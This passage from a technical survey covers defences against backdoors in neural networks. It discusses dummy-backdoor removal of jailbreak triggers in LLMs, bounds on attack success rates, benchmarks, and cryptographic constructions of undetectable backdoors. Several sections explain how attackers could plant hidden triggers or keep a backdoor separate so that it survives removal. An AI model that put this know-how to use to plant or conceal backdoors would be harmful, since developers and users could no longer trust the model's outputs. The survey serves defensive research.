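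Bouger and colleagues removed either the French or the positive-tone backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well the removal transferred to the other backdoors by averaging their attack success rates. Transfer rose quickly with the share of passages that contained the trigger, then levelled off. A higher learning rate also strengthened transfer, but this could be because heavier training damages backdoors in general, and they report no clean control at the higher rates.

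A bigger concern is that the triggers are similar. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that a model that learns to ignore one group of three strange words may partly learn to ignore strange words in general. When they replaced the positive-tone trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the weak transfer to their choice of backdoors, which had relatively little in common. Results from one pair are not enough to determine how much the similarity of the triggers matters.

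In Qwen3-8B, removing the backdoors changed the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by at most half a point. But the earlier training that planted them had already lowered the score from 74.7 to 70.0, which Bouger and colleagues attribute to the web text. A defender who planted extra backdoors this way might see a similar drop.

### A dummy backdoor

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a complete procedure. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger but must know what the attacker's backdoor does.

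Their main task was jailbreaking, in which the trigger makes a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They first checked whether different triggers change the model in similar ways. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, and $x^t$ is the same prompt with trigger $t$, the trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average difference over a set $D$ of prompts:

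$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_\ell(x^t)-h_\ell(x)\big)$$

They compared pairs of triggers by the cosine similarity of their TACs, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as an inserted string and a literary style.

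Two triggers that both produce harmful answers could look similar just because the answers are similar. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues looked for prompts on which the two triggers gave clearly different answers. The similarity remained high, but only four of 99 prompts qualified. They also compared the triggers with a jailbreak that works without a backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three answers were alike, the two triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak. Both checks support a shared mechanism, though on very few examples.

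For a recipient of a finished model, the procedure uses 200 examples with the dummy trigger and harmful answers, ordinary refusals to keep the model safe, and then 200 examples with the dummy trigger and refusals. It took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. The unknown backdoor's ASR before and after was:

| Model | Inserted string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
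| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.84% → 1.01% | 92.93% → 7.07% | 77.78% → 2.02% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.85% → 1.01% | 87.88% → 3.03% | 74.75% → 1.01% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.78% → 0.00% | 86.87% → 1.01% | 54.55% → 0.00% |

The dummy trigger was an inserted word in all nine cases, so removal carried over to triggers of quite different kinds. General helpfulness scores, out of 10, rose slightly in most of the Llama and Qwen models but fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points in Mistral.

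The style results may partly arise because old-fashioned language gets past the models' refusals, or past the keyword check that counts them. When Iwahana and colleagues used Bible-style wording as the dummy trigger, it produced harmful answers 72% to 86% of the time before they had trained any model on it. The inserted dummy word also had some effect before training. In the Llama model backdoored with the attacker's random string, the dummy word worked on a third of requests, compared with 5% without a trigger, which resembles the cross-activation seen in image models.

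Other defences, including CROW and BEEAR, did much worse on the same Llama model. CROW trains the model to keep neighbouring layers consistent. BEEAR searches for internal changes that cause harmful answers, then trains the model to resist those changes.

| Defence | Inserted string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84% | 92.93% | 77.78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58% | 87.88% | 24.24% |
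| CROW | 75.76% | 90.91% | 76.77% |
| BEEAR | 8.08% | 58.59% | 16.16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01% | 7.07% | 2.02% |

BEEAR reached 8.08% but left the model nearly useless, with a helpfulness score of 1.59. The fine-tuning row shows that refusals alone don't explain the dummy's success. It is still unclear whether the planting step is necessary, because Iwahana and colleagues report no run that skipped it but still trained on refusals with the dummy word inserted. Such a run might teach the model to refuse harmful requests whatever odd text surrounds them.

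(Ordinary defences also fail on models that combine images and text. *MTAttack* (2025) tested vision-language models with four triggers, each leading to its own target. Blurring, cropping or compressing the images left an ASR above 95% in LLaVA-1.5, though the attackers had prepared the triggers for such changes. Discarding the 20% of training examples that a detector rated most suspicious left 96.80%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on clean data, even twice as much as the attack had used, left more than 80%.)

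The dummy also worked against several unknown backdoors at once. Iwahana and colleagues put all three trigger types into one model and reduced their success rates from between 56.57% and 95.96% to between 0% and 4.04%. In this test, the defender trained the model and mixed the dummy examples into the poisoned data, so all the backdoors formed together. The dummy may be less effective if a recipient adds it after training. The test also covered only triggers with the same goal.

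On other tasks, the method worked as long as the dummy had the same goal as the attacker's backdoor. One backdoor made Mistral begin its answers with a fixed insult. When the defender received the model already trained, the method cut this backdoor's ASR from at least 96% to 3% or less. Another backdoor caused wrong answers to school mathematics problems. In a test where the defender trained the model, the method raised Llama's accuracy on problems containing the unknown trigger from 2.0% to 70.5%.

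Iwahana and colleagues then used the insult as the dummy against an unknown jailbreak backdoor. The jailbreak's ASR fell only from 79.80% to 61.62% in Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% in Qwen, and it rose slightly in Mistral, from 82.83% to 83.84%. The dummy's ASR fell to 2% or less in all three models.

### When backdoors share machinery, and when they don't

Both studies rest on the same reasoning. If two triggers act through the same internal machinery, training that disables the machinery for one trigger disables it for the other. A simplified calculation shows how much overlap this might take. Suppose each trigger shifts the model's activations in one direction, and removal erases exactly the dummy's direction. If the cosine between the two directions is $c$, the share of the unknown trigger's shift that remains is

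$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

With a cosine of 0.9, 44% of the shift remains, and with 0.7, 71% remains. If the behaviour needs at least half of the original shift, removal succeeds at 0.9 and fails at 0.7, which would explain the sharp threshold that Bouger and colleagues found. But Iwahana and colleagues almost eliminated backdoors whose similarity to the dummy was only about 0.6 to 0.8, so either those behaviours need most of the shift or the retraining disables more than one direction.

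If the cosine is 0, the whole shift remains. An attacker who wanted a backdoor to survive this kind of removal would therefore try to keep its mechanism separate from that of any dummy the defender is likely to plant. Neither study tested such an attacker. Bouger and colleagues mention the possibility in their discussion of ethics. Iwahana and colleagues leave it for future work but argue that it would be difficult, because the defender chooses the dummy after the attacker has delivered the model.

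That argument is weaker than it sounds. The failed test with the insult suggests that an attacker could often succeed by choosing an unexpected behaviour, without predicting the dummy trigger. The fixed-sentence backdoors also survived most attempts to remove them, although nobody had designed them to. Separation might make a backdoor less reliable, as hiding from UNMASK did, but nobody has measured that effect here.

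Removal sometimes transfers between backdoors with different behaviours. Bouger and colleagues saw transfer between language and letter case, and an earlier method called Locphylax reportedly works without knowledge of the attacker's goal. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted two known backdoors in an already poisoned model, trained the model to represent them alike, and removed both. The mean attack success rate of the attackers' backdoors fell from about 97% to 4.41%. In one model, the attacker's backdoor made the model begin each answer with "Aha", and the defender's made it answer "What can I say". Both behaviours are short, fixed openings, which may be easier to merge than an insult and a jailbreak.

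Iwahana and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, planting several dummy backdoors that cover many behaviours. This would require more resources and might reduce the model's quality. The defender still couldn't check whether a dummy overlaps with the attacker's backdoor, because both TAC and CASD require text that contains the unknown trigger. The defender can see only that the dummy has stopped working, but the dummy also stopped working in all three models where the jailbreak survived.

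## Testing whether a cleaned model can be accepted

A researcher who planted the triggers can test a repaired model by adding each trigger to test images and counting how often it still works. The recipient of a suspect model can run this test only with triggers reconstructed by a search, which may differ from the attacker's. A published attack success rate (ASR) therefore measures how well a repair method worked against triggers the researchers already knew.

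Disabling the reconstructed trigger isn't enough even when the model has only one backdoor, because other patterns may still produce the target label, as Abad and colleagues found. The recipient should therefore search the repaired model again, preferably with a different method.

The recipient can also test the procedure by planting several kinds of trigger in a copy of the model and running the same search and repair on it. If a planted warping trigger survives, an attacker's probably would too. Removing every planted trigger is weaker evidence that the procedure works, because the attacker may have used a kind the recipient didn't try.

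### Why the worst trigger matters

In the tests by Li and colleagues, neural attention distillation (NAD) left a mean attack success rate of 30.79% over ten triggers that shared a target label. Individual rates ranged from 11.31% for Trojan to 68.41% for Dynamic. An attacker who knows all ten triggers will use Dynamic, so 68.41% is a better measure of the danger than the mean. The mean also depends on which triggers the researchers include. Adding ten more that NAD removes completely would halve it to 15.4% without making the model safer.

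Even the highest rate is too low if the attacker can try every trigger on the same image. If trigger $k$ succeeds with probability $p_k$, and the successes are independent, at least one of the ten works with probability

$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{10}(1-p_k)$$

If the triggers succeed independently, the ten success rates that remained after NAD give a 98% chance that at least one trigger works on a given image. The successes are probably not independent, since an image that resists one trigger may resist others, so the real figure is likely between 68% and 98%. Researchers could measure it directly by counting the images on which at least one trigger works.

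### What 1,000 failed attempts show

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 images at random, adds one trigger to each, and never gets the attacker's label. If the trigger's true ASR is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting that probability to 5% gives the upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

So the ASR for this trigger is below about 0.3%. Other tests without a single success give these limits:

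| Test | Upper limit on ASR |
|---|---|
| One trigger on 500 images | 0.60% |
| One trigger on 1,000 images | 0.30% |
| Ten triggers on 1,000 images each, with 95% confidence in all ten limits together | 0.53% |
| One trigger on 100 images from a single class | 2.95% |

The last row matters for all-to-all backdoors, because a repair may fail for only one true class. A test with 1,000 images spread over ten classes has just 100 from each.

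The calculation requires independent images like those the model will process in use. A thousand crops of the same fifty photographs aren't independent, and the tester should leave out any images used in the repair. Even at an ASR of 0.3%, an attacker who can submit 1,000 different images has a 95% chance of at least one success.

A tester cannot reasonably require a cleaned model to have a lower attack success rate than a clean model. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 93% accuracy, whose mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, gives any particular wrong label to about 0.8% of images. The tester should therefore also try the trigger on a comparable clean model.

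None of this puts an upper bound on the attack success rate of an unknown trigger. For example, a thousand failed attempts with WaNet would not show that Dynamic also fails. In the model where pruning had almost removed WaNet, Dynamic still worked every time.

### What else to measure

A useful report on a repaired model would include:

| Measurement | What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
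| ASR | every trigger, the highest rate and the number of images | a low mean hiding a working trigger |
| Label assignment | separate results for all-to-one, all-to-all and all-to-random | assuming that success with one target label carries over |
| Combinations | triggers together as well as alone | missing a backdoor that needs several components |
| Accuracy on triggered inputs | share that the model classifies correctly | overlooking a trigger that now forces a different wrong label |
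| Clean accuracy | before and after the repair, for each class | accepting a model that the repair has damaged |
| False alarms | share of clean models or inputs flagged | trusting a detector that flags almost everything |

Ten triggers form 1,013 combinations of two or more. Testing each combination on 1,000 small images takes about a million classifications, which is feasible, but the order in which the triggers are applied can also matter. In the hybrid trigger of Li and colleagues, each new pattern is blended into the existing image at a weight of 25%, with the image weighted at 75%. The first of four patterns therefore ends up with a weight of $0.25\times0.75^3$, or about 10.5%, while the last has 25%. They found that the order affected how well the individual patterns worked later. A recipient who has recovered several weak fragments should try them together, at more than one strength.

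Success against one combination of triggers doesn't guarantee success against others. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that their image filter, TRIM, worked well on a model with two triggers, but they regard this as evidence for that set-up only, because other triggers may interact differently.

A small clean set also limits how precisely the recipient can measure clean accuracy. For a model that is about 90% accurate, the margin of error is 2.6 percentage points with 500 images and 0.6 with 10,000. Comparing the original and repaired models on the same images helps, but the recipient could still miss a small drop in accuracy.

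False alarms matter when backdoors are rare. HTell, the detector that feeds random numbers into a model's last layers, found 99.03% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of clean ones. If 100 of 100,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, HTell would flag about 99 of them along with about 2,100 clean models, so fewer than one in twenty flagged models would have a backdoor.

Many detector tests include too few clean models to measure this. Multi-Target Defense raised no false alarm on the one clean model tested for each dataset, but the formula above then rules out only false-alarm rates over 95%. With twenty clean models and no false alarms, the limit is still 13.9%. (GangSweep's published averages don't allow even this calculation.)

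The relevant rate for a filter is the share of clean inputs it flags. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report false-positive rates between 2.92% and 5.16% for TRIM on CIFAR-10, or roughly 300 to 500 of every 10,000 clean images.

### How benchmarks treat several triggers

Standard benchmarks cover multi-trigger backdoors poorly. The 2022 version of Pang and colleagues' test platform, TrojanZoo, has eight attacks, 14 defences and ten measures of how well a defence works, but it describes each attack in terms of one trigger and one target class. Pang and colleagues argue that attack success rate and loss of clean accuracy don't fully describe an attack, because an attacker can trade one for the other. Repairs involve a similar trade-off, so researchers should report results at several settings. Pang and colleagues also found that attackers can evade most individual defences by adapting to them.

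TrojAI, the US research programme, offers far more models (over 10,000, by Pang and colleagues' count), but its attacks are fixed in advance, so contestants cannot test how an attacker would respond to their detector. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* has separate metrics for detection and mitigation, and also covers natural vulnerabilities, which can cause false alarms.

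A more recent review, *SoK* (2025), examined 183 published defences and found that their tests often used weak attackers, small datasets and static triggers. Only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. The review then tested 15 defences against five attacks (BadNets, Blend, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus), none of which uses multiple triggers.

The closest thing to a multi-trigger benchmark is the poisoned dataset that Li and colleagues released, with ten triggers and three ways of assigning labels. They tested defences only on triggers planted in parallel, so it is unclear how those defences would handle their sequential or hybrid attacks. In their comparison with earlier work, they also list at most two triggers for Hou and colleagues, who had planted fifty in one model.

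### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better benchmarks would not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. In their definition, the attacker trains a model $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change an input slightly and flip the model's answer. Let $h$ be a model from honest training, and let a test $A$ output 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

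$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|\le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, the security parameter. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $n$, so the test flags backdoored and honest models at almost the same rate.

The first theorem covers testers who can run the model but cannot see inside it. It applies to any training procedure, provided that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats one part of the input as a message and another as its digital signature, and changes the output if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce valid signatures, and each message needs its own, so seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help a defender make a new one.

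A defender with the weights may be able to see the signature check, although reading it doesn't reveal an input that would pass. The second theorem removes this possibility for a simpler kind of model, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes an implementation.) The model has one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights $g_i$ and random offsets $b_i$, and training sets only the output weights $w_i$:

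$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since $\cos(2\pi(u+\tfrac12))=-\cos(2\pi u)$, every term changes sign, and so does the model's output. To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish these weights from ordinary random ones. That is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are infeasible even for quantum computers.

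Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar proof for one-hidden-layer networks with random weights and ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. They assume that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is computationally hard.

These theorems do not show that BadNets or the ten triggers of Li and colleagues are undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think backdoors planted by data poisoning can probably be detected. The guarantees also describe what happens as $n$ grows, so they don't establish that a particular model is large enough to hide a backdoor. In the cosine construction, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one version from the other.

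Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness of the cosine construction, which is that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples. Their own construction gives the key holder a provable advantage in deeper networks, but a different one, the ability to change an input greatly while the output stays almost the same. The construction requires whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer that compresses them, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.

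Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study a case closer to the classifiers discussed so far. They add a faint pattern to some weights of a trained image classifier and cover it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the result from a clean model with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6% for three types of network. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across all tests, where 0 is random guessing.

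The proof depends on the comparison with a noisy model, since anyone with the original weights could immediately see that they had changed. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector should accept a noisy model that behaves like the clean one. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends undetectable backdoors to pre-trained image classifiers.

### What an attacker can hide through poisoned labels

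An attacker who can only poison the data has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that a model trained on poisoned data learns the rule for which inputs are triggers from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and learn the rule about as well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, the attacker's training will fail too.

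Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together. When the secret was designed to be cryptographically hard to learn, both did no better than chance.

Kaneko's result does not contradict the 2022 theorems, whose attackers change the code or the random numbers as well as the labels. It gives little help to someone who has just downloaded a model, because the defender needs examples labelled as triggered or not, though these might become available after an attack. The result covers reconstructing the rule, but not detecting or removing a backdoor.

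### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some repairs may work even when the backdoor can't be detected. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Its methods use the suspect model only on inputs where it is probably right, then use those answers to work out the answer for a suspicious input. The number of triggers doesn't matter, provided the model is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs.

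Suppose the correct answer is $3x+2$, but a backdoor makes the model give a false answer at $x=0.9$. The defender queries the model at two random points, say 0.2 and 0.5, and gets 2.6 and 3.5. The line through these two results gives the correct answer at 0.9, which is 4.7, without using the model's false answer there. Repeating this with other points and taking the median protects against occasional wrong answers at the sampled points. With many input variables, the defender picks random points on a line through the suspicious input. The method needs no labelled data.

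The method requires the true answers to be close to a linear function and ordinary inputs to be spread evenly over a bounded, convex region. It also magnifies small errors, so with 1,000 input variables, guaranteeing an answer within 1 unit requires a model that is usually within 0.00005. A version that uses some clean labelled data relaxes this accuracy requirement considerably if the noise in the true labels is harmless. Another version handles polynomials.

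A different method produces a whole clean model for yes-or-no questions about strings of bits. If each bit is $+1$ or $-1$, any such function is a sum of products of bits, each with a coefficient. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$$

The method works if every non-zero coefficient in the true function is at least $\tau$ in absolute value and the model is wrong on no more than $(\tau/12)^2$ of random inputs. For the majority vote, $\tau$ is ½ and the permitted error is 0.17%. A backdoor within this limit can change each coefficient by at most 0.0035, too little to hide one of the four large terms or create another. The defender queries the model to find the large terms, then estimates their coefficients from clean labelled examples. Any sufficiently accurate model gives the same list of terms, so the attacker cannot influence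 the result.

The defender can check the accuracy requirement. If the model makes no errors on about 1,725 random examples, the calculation used earlier for triggers gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.17%. The requirements on the true labels and the inputs are usually assumptions, and neither fits photographs, which are nothing like grids of uniformly random pixels.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no such method can work efficiently for every kind of data. If the correct labels have no structure, the defender cannot use the model's answer on one input to infer the correct answer on another. They must either trust the model on the suspicious input or find the answer elsewhere. Querying the suspect model is then no better than collecting new labelled examples and training from scratch.
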